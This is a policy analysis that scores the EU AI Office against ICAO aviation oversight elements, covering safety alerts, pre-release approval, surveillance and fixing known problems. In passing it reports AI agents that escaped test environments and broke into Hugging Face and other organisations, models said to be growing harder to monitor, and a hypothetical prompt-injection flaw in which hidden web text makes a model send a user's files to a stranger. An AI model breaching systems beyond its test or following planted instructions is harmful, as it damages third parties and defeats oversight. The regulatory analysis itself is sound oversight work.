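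Two incidents in July 2026 showed why a channel in the other direction would be useful. An AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, because a configuration mistake had left the supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Both companies had trusted test environments that failed to contain their models, and other developers could easily have had the same problem.

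Soares reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called Europe's response to the Hugging Face intrusion "silence". The criticism may be unfair, since the AI Office may have contacted developers privately. The Office had no enforcement powers until 2 August, but it did not need them to tell developers to check their test environments.

### An example: one flaw in several models

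Suppose mechanics find a cracked valve on an airliner, and the supplier sells the same valve to three aircraft manufacturers. The airline reports the crack to the manufacturer and its own aviation authority. The authority responsible for the aircraft's design decides whether the flaw is dangerous and, if it is, issues an airworthiness directive. Authorities can also issue directives for the other two manufacturers' designs or for the valve itself. They send this information to the countries where the aircraft are registered, which make the repair mandatory and have registers showing who owns the aircraft. In an emergency, this can happen within days.

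In a hypothetical but plausible case, a security researcher finds that hidden text on a web page can make Provider A's model send a user's private files to a stranger. Three other providers trained their models in a similar way, so those models probably have the same flaw. Thousands of firms have built products on the four models.

The researcher must first work out whom to tell, because none of the three channels quite fits. The researcher doesn't work with Provider A, hasn't built a product on its model, and has no complaint about a particular AI system. The sensible choice would be to tell Provider A, and perhaps also write to the AI Office or the Scientific Panel, which can raise an alert. If the flaw has already caused serious harm, Provider A may have to report it as a serious incident.

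The AI Office should be able to check the flaw quickly by trying the trick on all four models through access that any customer can buy. It can then talk to Provider A and, if necessary, request that it reduce the risk, but that request binds only Provider A.

The AI Office could send the other three providers requests for information. It contacted dozens of companies in August 2026, so it can write to several at once. A question such as "How does your model handle hidden instructions of this kind?" would also work as a warning. But a request has to concern the provider's duties under the Act, and only providers of the most capable models have safety duties under Article 55. For a smaller model, the Office would have to find another legal basis or send an informal email. It would also have to describe the flaw without revealing Provider A's business secrets.

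The firms that built products on the models are harder to reach. There is no register of them like the register of aircraft, so the AI Office would depend on the four providers to pass on the warning. It could publish a notice instead, but unlike a notice about a cracked valve, this one could show attackers how to steal files. The AI Office would therefore have to warn the developers in confidence, give them time to fix the flaw and only then tell everyone else. Cybersecurity specialists already do this and call it coordinated disclosure.

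National authorities should be the easiest group to warn, because the AI Office provides the secretariat for their board and already works with them on investigations.

A provider that runs its model on its own servers can repair it once for all its customers, while airlines have to replace a faulty valve on every aircraft. This advantage over aviation disappears if the provider has published the weights, because every firm with a copy then has to make the repair itself.

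The EU's reporting system for ordinary software and connected devices is closer to aviation's. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, and national cybersecurity teams share the reports through a common platform. ICAO judges the state as a whole, so a channel outside the AI Office could count. But it isn't clear how far the Act covers a model that customers only use over the internet, and the reporting duty wouldn't apply to the researcher's flaw until somebody exploited it.

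### The marks for CE-5

The strict score for this element is 25% and the lenient score is 100%. The lenient score is based on a single question, so it provides almost no information about the AI Office. A full audit could put the score anywhere between the two.

**Q17. Does the staff have written procedures? Without public evidence.** The recruitment call and the whistleblower procedures suggest that the Office has manuals, but their contents are unknown. ICAO tells states to "develop and publish" their technical guidance, which could justify failing the Office. But ICAO's auditors accept internal manuals as evidence, so it would be harsh to fail the Office for not publishing its manuals.

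**Q18. Does the staff have adequate tools and facilities? Without public evidence.** The AI Office has contracted for suitable tools and has a legal right to generous access. However, there is little public evidence of what the contractors have delivered or how the Office would protect a developer's weights. Publishing a list of completed tests, without their questions, would do much to answer this question.

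**Q19. Is there guidance for industry? Satisfied.** The guidelines, the template and the Service Desk do what ICAO asks, and the voluntary Code of Practice adds detail on safety. The guidance came late and doesn't bind the courts, but a company that wants to comply can find out fairly easily what the Commission expects.

**Q20. Is there a rapid channel for safety-critical information? Without public evidence.** This is the closest of the four to a failed mark. The AI Office could be warning developers and national authorities in confidence, and for some flaws it should. But a channel for thousands of downstream firms could hardly be secret, because they would have to know about it to use it. The mark would change to failed if the Commission confirmed that it has no such channel, and to satisfied if it published a procedure covering all three groups.

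## Approval before an activity begins (critical element 6)

CE-6 is the first element that concerns a regulator's dealings with companies rather than its laws, rules, staff and manuals. In aviation, an airline can't carry passengers until the authority has checked it and issued a certificate. The AI Act has no such step for general-purpose models. The developer of a very large model has to tell the Commission about it, but can release it without waiting for a reply. It is therefore debatable whether CE-6 applies to the AI Office at all.

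### How an airline gets its certificate

Under CE-6, a state must have documented processes to ensure that people and organisations meet the requirements before they use a licence, certificate, authorisation or approval. The Chicago Convention itself requires a certificate of airworthiness for every aircraft on international flights (Article 31) and licences for the crew (Article 32). Its annexes add certificates for airlines, maintenance and training organisations, and international airports.

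ICAO sets out the usual steps in its manual. For a new airline with four leased aircraft, they would look roughly like this:

1. The airline tells the authority what it plans to do, and the authority involves any other public bodies that need to know.
2. Inspectors review the airline's documents, including its operating procedures and the competence of its key staff.
3. They visit the airline to see whether it is organised and equipped to do what its manuals promise.
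4. If the airline wants an exemption from a rule, they assess its supporting study and grant the exemption with conditions, or refuse it.
5. The airline proposes a corrective action plan for each deficiency, and the authority accepts or rejects the actions and the deadlines.
6. The authority issues the certificate, which states the operating conditions and any limits.

By the last step, the airline must have fixed each deficiency to the authority's satisfaction, or the authority must have accepted a plan for fixing it, with temporary safeguards if necessary. An airline could therefore start flying while still rewriting part of a training manual, if the authority has agreed to this.

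The authority keeps a file with the application, the airline's manual, the inspection records, the corrective action plans and evidence that the airline carried them out. Inspectors note on their checklists which manual pages they read and which equipment they looked at. If there is an accident years later, somebody can work out from the file why the authority approved the airline.

If the authority lacks a specialist, it can use an outside one, which ICAO says happens frequently with aerodromes. The authority must first check the specialist's competence and possible conflicts of interest, then approve the working methods, define what the specialist has to deliver and validate the results. The state remains responsible for the certificate.

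### What a model developer sends to the AI Office

The duty to notify applies only to models above the computing threshold for systemic risk. Providers have at most two weeks from when they know that a model will cross it, and the European Commission's *Article 52*, the current text of the law on its AI Act website, requires them to notify "without delay". The Act's preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, justifies the early deadline on the grounds that training a large model takes a lot of planning and developers allocate the computing power in advance. Most developers should therefore have to notify well before release.

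The notification must include the information showing that the model meets the condition. A calculation of the computing power could be enough, with no safety tests. The AI Office learns from the notification that a model is large, which is useful, but learns little about whether the developer has handled the risks.

*EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a guide by the law firm Steptoe, explains that providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them before first placing them on the market. They can do this themselves or use independent testers. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before release.

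Companies that have signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice also give the AI Office their safety framework and a model report for each model. The report describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It is normally due by the time the model reaches the market, but a company that sends an interim report by then can take up to 15 more business days to send the full version.

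None of these documents is an application, and the AI Office doesn't approve them.

| Airline | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|
| Applies for a certificate | Notifies the Commission of the computing power used |
| Submits its manuals | Sends a framework and a model report, if it signed the Code |
| Inspectors audit it on site | The AI Office may evaluate the model |
| Fixes deficiencies or agrees a plan before starting | No equivalent |
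| Receives a certificate with conditions | No equivalent |

### What the AI Office can do when they arrive

The Commission has to make a decision on a notification only if the provider claims that its model is an exception to the stricter class. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision and doesn't stop the provider from releasing the model in the meantime. The Commission must also keep a public list of models with systemic risk. Being on the list means that a model is subject to stricter rules, not that the Commission has approved it.

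If the AI Office is not satisfied with what it reads, it can send questions or invite the provider to a structured dialogue about its internal testing and safeguards. It can also evaluate the model, but Article 92 of the AI Act requires it to consult the board of national authorities first and to have a legal ground, such as insufficient information from the provider.

Forcing a change can take longer still. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It doesn't need an evaluation to seek a withdrawal or interim measures, but it still has to start the process and justify it. In aviation, the airline has to show that it deserves the certificate, and inspectors can wait until it does.

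Article 92 does not make evaluation a condition of release, although the press has sometimes made the system sound more like aviation's. For example, Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, summarised the new powers as allowing the Commission to "evaluate models before release". It is unclear how early the AI Office could begin an evaluation, because a developer could argue that its unreleased model is still in development and therefore outside the Act's definition.

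### Does the element apply?

The simplest reading is that CE-6 doesn't apply, because EU lawmakers chose not to license general-purpose models. ICAO's wording is about the holders of a licence or approval, and model providers don't hold one. ICAO also leaves CE-6 out for accident investigators. This no-licence reading makes all four CE-6 questions not applicable.

The AI Omnibus of July 2026 suggests that the EU deliberately left AI models without pre-market checks. The law made the Commission responsible for pre-market assessments of AI systems that the AI Office supervises and that already needed third-party assessment, but it added no such checks for the models underlying those systems.

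The problem with this reading is that ICAO uses "not applicable" for activities that a state doesn't have, and companies do release AI models in the EU. A state that let airlines fly without certificates would still have to answer ICAO's questions, even if its parliament had chosen that policy. The defence of the AI Office has to be that ICAO's annexes require certificates for airlines, while no international agreement requires them for AI models.

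Air navigation providers, such as air traffic control organisations, are a closer match to the AI Office's case. ICAO doesn't require states to certify them, though some do. According to ICAO's manual, CE-6 still applies to these providers and "addresses how the State ensures that the service providers effectively comply" with national safety law. ICAO's examples include the minimum distances between aircraft on radar and staff training.

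On this compliance reading, a state must have a way to check that requirements are met, but it doesn't have to issue a certificate. The AI Office would have to show how it makes sure that a developer has met its duties, for example by reading the model report and following up on gaps.

The analogy is imperfect because many states provide air traffic control themselves, so they may know their provider much better than the AI Office knows a company in California. The passage on air navigation also doesn't mention timing, but the general definition of CE-6 includes the word "before", without which CE-6 would be hard to distinguish from surveillance (CE-7). It seems reasonable to read the two together.

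### A model released the day after notification

Suppose a developer plans a training run just below the computing threshold. On 1 March it decides to extend the run past the threshold. It notifies the Commission on 14 March and releases the model on 15 March, after rushing its own safety tests.

The notification is just within the deadline. A developer that had planned to cross the threshold from the start would be late and could face a fine, but the late notice wouldn't make the release illegal, because Article 52 doesn't make release conditional on notification.

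On the evening of 14 March, the AI Office might have only a calculation of computing power. If the developer has signed the Code, the Office probably also has the developer's framework, and a model report is due the next day, perhaps in interim form. If the developer hasn't signed, the Office has to ask for any other information. It can send a request for information by the morning but can't realistically evaluate the model by then. Interim measures would also be difficult, because crossing the threshold isn't an infringement.

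Under the no-licence reading, an auditor would write nothing about this under CE-6, because the AI Office had no approval to give and so did not omit anything the law required. Whether it examined the model in April would fall under CE-7.

Under the compliance reading, the auditor would ask how the EU knew that the developer had tested the model properly before customers could use it. The EU would have to answer that it didn't know and had relied on the developer. An aviation auditor would disapprove of an airline that notified the authority about its aircraft one day and carried passengers the next.

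The compliance reading seems better because it can distinguish between supervisors that behave differently. One AI Office might read every model report within two days and call the developer about missing tests, while another might file the reports and open them only after an incident. The no-licence reading would treat the two identically because neither would have the power to license. The scorecard therefore uses the compliance reading for its main result.

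This score seems a little unfair to the AI Office, which can't give itself the power to hold up a release, but ICAO assesses the state rather than the agency.

### Should frontier models need a licence?

CE-6 doesn't settle whether licensing AI would be a good idea. Aviation authorities certify airlines partly because a crash is irreversible. Supporters of licensing AI make a similar argument about models with published weights, for which a check after release may come too late.

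They also doubt that companies will hold back voluntarily. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels has warned that fierce competition is pushing powerful models out without sufficient safety testing. If so, a company that delays a release for more testing loses customers to one that doesn't, and a rule that binds every company would remove some of that pressure.

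In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would bar companies from deploying the most advanced AI systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. This is close to licensing, but companies would only have to take part, and the bill sets no standard that a model must meet.

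Critics worry that licensing would harm competition. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group licensing with other policies meant to keep powerful AI in few hands. They argue that such policies are hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on a few companies, whose failures would affect everyone. A university or start-up, unlike a large developer, may not be able to afford a department to handle licence applications.

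In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. In May 2025, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI had commercial reasons for both positions, since a licence can keep out smaller rivals but also slow down the company that holds it, so neither statement is strong evidence for or against requiring approval.

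The July 2026 breaches at Hugging Face and other organisations are awkward for both supporters and opponents of licensing. They show that models can do real damage, but a licence for release would have done little to prevent them because they happened during AI companies' own tests. Some supporters would require licences earlier. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposed them for training large models as well.

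People who want much tougher enforcement in the EU don't necessarily want licences. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The three organisations point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, for example on computing power and evaluation results, and call for the AI Office to use its existing powers in full, up to removing models from the market. In Uuk's summary, they don't ask for approval before release.

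Not requiring licences seems sensible for now, because a licence needs a standard to measure the applicant against. An aviation inspector can compare an airline's maintenance records with detailed rules, but the AI Office has no binding limit on risk. If it had to issue licences next year with a safety unit of about 36 people, it would probably either take a very long time or approve nearly everything. Approving nearly everything could be worse than having no licences, since the public would assume that approved models were safe. Aviation learned the danger of weak certification with the Boeing 737 MAX.

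As a middle option, the EU could require a waiting period before the release of models with systemic risk. It already has one for large mergers, which companies must notify to the Commission and generally can't complete until it clears them. The first phase of that review normally takes 25 working days. The wait for models could be shorter, say two weeks after the model report. The AI Office would then learn about a model before the public does, instead of on the same day, and would have time to read the report and ask questions. It wouldn't need to certify anything, and could use its existing powers if it found a serious problem. Developers would complain about the delay, and some might release their models in Europe later than elsewhere.

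### The marks for CE-6

| Question | No-licence reading | Compliance reading |
|---|---|---|
| Q21 Permission before the activity | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Q22 Documented process for examining submissions | Not applicable | Without public evidence |
| Q23 Qualified staff or supervised delegates | Not applicable | Without public evidence |
| Q24 Deficiencies closed before release | Not applicable | Failed |
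| Strict and lenient score | None | 0% |

The whole scorecard has 30 applicable questions under the compliance reading and 27 under the no-licence reading, which would raise the AI Office's total scores somewhat.

**Q21. Does the developer need permission before the activity? Not applicable.** The developer doesn't need permission, but the question doesn't apply under the compliance reading. That reading depends on what ICAO says about air navigation, where a state doesn't have to issue certificates, so it would be inconsistent to use the same passage to apply CE-6 and then fail the AI Office for having no certificates. Anyone who considers permission essential can mark Q21 failed, and the score for CE-6 would still be 0%, with one more applicable question in the total.

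**Q22. Is there a documented process for examining what developers submit? Without public evidence.** The European Commission's July 2026 rules on evaluations and fines don't cover the routine reading of notifications, frameworks and model reports. The AI Office could easily have an internal procedure for this. To satisfy the question, the procedure would need something like a checklist for model reports, a deadline for the first reading and a record of the reader's conclusions.

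**Q23. Do qualified staff or supervised delegates do the examining? Without public evidence.** The safety unit presumably reads the reports, and it has qualified people. The preamble to the omnibus asks the Commission to give the Office enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise, which suggests lawmakers weren't sure it had them. Nobody outside the Office knows who reads a given report or how long they spend on it.

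The rules for outside experts are better documented. The experts must declare their interests and the Commission checks their independence, which covers much of what ICAO asks about conflicts of interest. But the regulation doesn't require the Commission to approve the experts' methods or validate their results, and it concerns full evaluations, which most models may never undergo.

**Q24. Must deficiencies be closed before release? Failed.** The developer can release a model while the AI Office still has questions about it, or before the Office has read anything. Interim measures could stop a release in an extreme case, whereas an airline can't start flying with even a minor deficiency unless the authority has accepted a plan to address it.

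The strongest objection to this mark is that signatories of the Code commit not to release a model until they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. That commitment probably prevents some bad releases, but it leaves the developer to decide whether its own deficiencies are closed, and in aviation the authority decides that. A supervisor without licences can still agree with a company that it will fix a known problem before launch, so Q24 applies, although one could argue that "before release" makes no sense without a licence. If the AI Office published a procedure for such agreements and showed that companies followed it, the mark could change without a new law.

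## Continuous surveillance (critical element 7)

Developers can release a model without the AI Office's approval, so most of the Office's checks have to come afterwards. It made its first formal checks in August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, by sending questions to more than 30 companies. It has since sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. But there is no public sign that it checks each developer on a schedule, which is most of what ICAO means by surveillance.

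### What CE-7 requires

A state must have documented processes for planning inspections, audits and monitoring "on a continuous basis", so that it can "proactively ensure" that approval holders still meet the requirements. An authority that only reacted to accidents would fail this element, even if it investigated them well.

ICAO distinguishes a surveillance programme, which covers a whole field such as all of a country's airlines, from a surveillance plan, which applies the programme to one company. The programme sets the types of checks, how often inspectors carry them out, what each check covers and which method they follow, from notifying the company to closing the last deficiency.

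For example, a programme might require an audit of every airline's maintenance every two years and ten inspections of its parked aircraft each year. The plan for a particular airline would then say which bases the inspectors visit and in which months. If the airline had several incidents or doubled its fleet, the authority could bring the next audit forward. These frequencies are invented, because ICAO's manual doesn't set any. Each state chooses the period within which inspectors must cover everything that matters at a company, and the manual refers to other ICAO guidance for details.

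ICAO wants authorities to supplement scheduled inspections with random or unannounced ones where needed, for example to check whether a company has fixed a problem, or to follow up an incident or a whistleblower's report. Inspectors grade their findings by severity, which determines how quickly the company has to act. They also keep the checklists, meeting minutes and follow-up reports.

CE-7 also requires the authority to supervise the people who carry out checks on its behalf. For example, if private doctors examine pilots for the authority, it has to supervise the doctors. The AI Office's equivalents of these doctors are the outside experts who evaluate models for the Commission. Testers whom a developer hires do not act for the Office, although the Office can ask the developer about them.

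CE-7 refers to approval holders, but all four questions apply to the AI Office. As under CE-6, this is because the manual's passage on surveillance also covers air navigation providers, which don't need a certificate.

### The requests of August 2026

Mätzler dates the AI Office's first requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The later date can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August, citing a Commission spokesman, that the requests had already gone out. The confusion may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (Boursorama, 2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers and should know when their letters arrived, so 24 August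 is almost certainly correct.

The requests covered two subjects:

- **Safety and security:** The Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they protect them against physical, human and AI-related risks, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how the developers monitor them once they are on the market.
- **Copyright and training data:** It asked companies that had not published detailed training summaries, and had not joined its informal dialogues, to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

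It isn't clear how many companies got the safety questions. Mondaq says the second set went to more than 30 companies, while Borak and Boursorama give that number for all the requests combined. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on their Article 55 duties, which suggests that everyone got a common set and some got more. The Commission didn't publish a list of recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a Swiss news report from October, named OpenAI and Anthropic.

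Virkkunen later described testing by external experts as an obligation under the AI Act for very capable models. That seems too strong, since the Act also lets providers do their own evaluations. But the Code of Practice commits its signatories to using independent evaluators in most cases, so the question was fair in their case.

### Did the companies have to answer?

According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In some areas of EU law, a company must answer a formal decision requesting information but not a simple request. Mondaq describes this distinction for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. A company can ignore a simple request about a chatbot, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer.

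The August 2026 requests concerned models, however, and Mondaq says that ignoring a request about models can lead to a fine. Article 91, as adopted in 2024, obliges the provider to supply the information and doesn't mention two kinds of request. So the companies probably had to answer, despite the title. A provider that hadn't replied could have cited the title in its defence, but no dispute about this has become public so far.

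Each request had to set a deadline, but neither the Commission nor any recipient has published one. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the companies had replied by 9 November, 11 weeks after the letters went out, and that the AI Office was analysing their answers (DN, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). She was talking about the safety questions, so it is less certain that every company that owed a training summary had also replied. The replies are confidential.

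She also revealed that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November, about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed afterwards. Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. By 4 December, no information on the replies had been made public.

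The companies could argue that some of this falls outside the AI Office's powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. If it doesn't, the Office could ask about a model that is on sale but perhaps not about the developer's internal tests of the next one, even though the summer's incidents happened during tests.

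### Has the AI Office evaluated a model itself?

As of 4 December 2026, there is no public record of an evaluation under Article 92. The AI Office may have tested models through ordinary paid access, which requires no special legal power, but it hasn't published any results.

In May 2026, before the powers applied, the Commission depended on the companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, and that the Commission hadn't yet decided which of its departments or agencies would use it. The Commission had held four or five meetings about Anthropic's Mythos, but CNA's *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cybersecurity model* reported that they hadn't yet covered access. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly.

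Since August, the Commission has been able to order access to models. In September it was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. It could evaluate a model on the developer's infrastructure in the meantime, so the unfinished environments explain only part of the delay.

The legal sequence probably explains more. One ground for an evaluation is that the replies to the AI Office's requests are insufficient, and the Office has to read them before it can decide that. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays Euronews' reporting, says the Office contacted the two companies because the documents they had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. If the formal replies are insufficient too, the Office would have a ground for an evaluation.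 The three organisations behind the November open letter to EU leaders want the Commission to move on to evaluations, which suggests that they hadn't heard of one either.

### What developers have to send in

The AI Office receives some information without requesting it, such as incident reports and notifications of models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission, providers must file the notifications through a secure platform called EU SEND. But they keep the technical documentation until the Office asks for it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

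Signatories of the Code's safety chapter normally have to update the model reports for their most capable models at least every six months, which is the closest thing to a fixed inspection interval for general-purpose AI. But the companies inspect themselves and send the results to the AI Office, so the reports are useful only if someone there reads them critically.

Incident reports have a similar limitation. According to a news report carried by Euronext, the stock exchange operator, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the summer's incidents before they became public. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the Commission didn't pass the news on to Parliament.

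In November, Virkkunen gave a less flattering account than the officials did. She said the Commission had received reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some incidents from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The AI Office therefore can't rely on incident reports alone, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

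### Alerts, complaints and whistleblowers

Other people can also tell the AI Office that something is wrong:

| Channel | Who can use it | Can they stay anonymous? | Does it cover the duties on models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | Scientific Panel | No | Yes |
| Downstream complaint | Firms that build AI systems on the model | No | Yes |
| Complaint tool | Anyone | No | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to the provider | Yes | Yes |

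A qualified alert has the most legal weight, because it can justify an evaluation. Under Article 90, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The Commission can then choose whether to use its powers, but it must inform the board of national authorities before using them.

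An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With 60 members, that means 31 votes. This requirement protects providers from alerts based on one expert's hunch, but gathering the votes could be slow in an emergency.

According to the news service MLex, the Commission intended in August 2025 to rely on these alerts during the year before it had enforcement powers. But it didn't announce the panel's members until 1 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026), so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten of those twelve months. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself, according to the Commission.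 There is no public record of any alert. By October, an alert about OpenAI or Anthropic might have added little beyond a ground for an evaluation, since the Office was already questioning both companies.

Downstream providers have to sign their complaints. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) promises them a reference number and confidential treatment, but no deadline for a decision. They may worry more about their supplier, because the company they complain about can get access to the file to defend itself, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A start-up that depends on a single model might well decide not to complain.

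The whistleblower tool is more promising for safety, because insiders can know about skipped tests or ignored warnings. It is the oldest of the three online channels, launched at the end of November 2025 according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), which lists employees, contractors, shareholders and board members among its eligible users. They can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without revealing their names. However, Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* notes that legal protection against retaliation only began in August 2026, so anyone who used the tool in its first eight months took a greater risk.

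The Commission has published no figures on the use of any of these channels, so the number of reports the AI Office has received is not publicly known.

### Planned and reactive checks

ICAO's method combines planned and reactive checks. Most of the AI Office's known surveillance is reactive. When the European Commission announced the start of enforcement, the "monitoring tools" it listed were the three online channels, which all depend on someone else noticing a problem. The questions of 6 November were a reaction to incidents.

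The August requests about training data look more like a planned check. The AI Office seems to have applied a simple criterion, writing to the companies that lacked a summary and had not taken part in its dialogues. The safety requests are harder to classify. The press linked them to the summer's hacking incidents, but the questions about external testing and monitoring concern routine duties, and the Office would probably have asked them anyway.

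The AI Office also follows the technology in general. In November it presented overviews of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's advisory forum, which represents industry, civil society and others. These overviews are useful background for deciding whom to inspect, but they don't show whether any particular company follows the rules.

On 2 December 2026, the Commission sent requests to Google, Apple and Meta about apps that generate fake nude images. These requests don't count toward this element because, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission sent them under the Digital Services Act.

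### One provider over twelve months

OpenAI is a good test case because its dealings with the AI Office are unusually well documented. The table compares a hypothetical surveillance plan, modelled on aviation, with the Office's known activity between December 2025 and November 2026.

| Period | What an aviation-style plan might contain | Known activity |
|---|---|---|
| December to February | Audit of how OpenAI assesses risks, and a check on last year's deficiencies | None |
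| March to May | Unannounced visit to check the security of the weights and the test environments | Talks about access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, which OpenAI had offered |
| June to August | Full evaluation of the most capable model | OpenAI reports an incident; the Office sends its first request |
| September to November | Review of how OpenAI monitors its models, and follow-up of all findings | OpenAI replies; the Office sends more questions |

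The comparison is unfair to the AI Office in one respect, because the Office had no enforcement powers for the first eight months. It might also have done more than the public knows, for instance in the informal dialogues. Its questions covered several of the right subjects, including security, external testing and monitoring after release.

Still, OpenAI described its own practices in all of these contacts, and there is no sign that anyone from the AI Office checked the description. An aviation inspector would read the airline's answers and then go to the hangar to check them. After the July incident, an authority with a surveillance plan would probably have moved up its visit to the test environments.

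The authority could also see from the plan what it had not yet examined. If inspectors had skipped the audit of risk assessments because of the incident, the audit would still be on the list for the following year. If the authority relied on requests alone, a subject that never made the news could go unexamined for years.

But an aviation-style plan would take a lot of staff time. Suppose the evaluation takes 2,000 hours, reading the safety reports takes 400, and the audit, visit and follow-up take 1,600. That is 4,000 hours per developer, so a dozen developers would take 48,000 hours, or 32 people working 1,500 hours a year. The safety unit has about 36 people, who also have other work. The AI Office would have to inspect the most capable developers often and the others rarely, which ICAO allows if the authority chooses based on risk.

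### The marks for CE-7

The AI Office fails one of the four questions, and there is no public evidence on the other three. Both scores are 0%, but the lenient score is based on a single question.

**Q25. Is there a published surveillance programme? Without public evidence.** The Commission hasn't published one, but the AI Office may have an internal one, as with the staffing method in Q11. To satisfy this question, the Office would have to show which types of checks it uses, how often and for which providers. Many aviation authorities would also find this difficult.

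**Q26. Is there a surveillance plan for each provider? Without public evidence.** The Office treats providers differently, because it sent extra questions to providers of models with systemic risk and then to two companies. It may have been following a plan or reacting to the news. Individual plans should stay confidential anyway, because a company that read its plan would know about any surprise inspections in advance.

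**Q27. Does the authority carry out inspections, including unannounced ones, and follow up reports? Failed.** The AI Office does follow up reports, as the November questions show. But it has no right to enter a developer's premises to check its models, so it can't make unannounced visits. The Office also failed Q2 because of this gap in the law, so the gap counts against it twice. ICAO's questions overlap in the same way, because a state without the legal power to inspect usually can't show any inspections either.

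A better objection is that AI needs a different kind of surprise inspection. The Office could use another name to buy access to a model and test whether its safeguards work as the developer claims. If the Office published evidence that it does this regularly, the mark could reasonably change to "satisfied". The strict score would then be 25% and the lenient score 100%.

**Q28. Does the authority supervise its external evaluators and keep records? Without public evidence.** The public record doesn't show whether the Office has supervised anyone under its rules for outside experts, and its contractors' work is confidential.

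An auditor would also want to see how the Office handles people with more than one role. Alessandro Abate, its lead scientific adviser, is on the Scientific Panel's published list of members, so he could vote on an alert to the office he advises. Adam Gleave, another member, co-founded FAR.AI, which leads one of the Office's testing contracts. Neither overlap is necessarily improper, since the Act requires the panel to be independent of AI providers but not of the AI Office, and the Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest. But the Office should record how it handles such overlaps before it relies on these experts in a dispute with a developer.

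## Resolving safety issues (critical element 8)

The AI Office fails two of the four questions on getting known problems fixed, and there is no public evidence on the other two. It had a serious case to work on almost from the start. In July 2026, OpenAI told the Commission that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, and in November the AI Office was still asking what OpenAI had changed. Aviation authorities also find this element hard, which has the lowest world average of the eight (57.1%).

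### What CE-8 requires

CE-8 requires the state to have a documented process for resolving known safety issues in good time, with enforcement if necessary, and to record the progress, including what the company did. An auditor would probably object if an inspector phoned an airline and got a faulty fire extinguisher replaced but nobody recorded it.

ICAO lists four sources of safety issues. The AI Office has at least a rough equivalent for three of them:

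| Source in aviation | Equivalent at the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Deficiencies that the authority finds itself | Gaps in companies' answers to its questions |
| Reports of safety events | Reports of serious incidents |
| Negative trends | Its own overviews of incidents and new capabilities |
| Accident and incident investigations | None, because the EU has no independent investigator for AI |

ICAO wants everyone in aviation to report every safety event they know of. The authority should put the reports into one database with a standard format and a common taxonomy of events, so that it can count similar events and notice when they become more frequent. ICAO recommends a taxonomy compatible with ECCAIRS, a European reporting system. The EU therefore already has experience with this kind of database in aviation.

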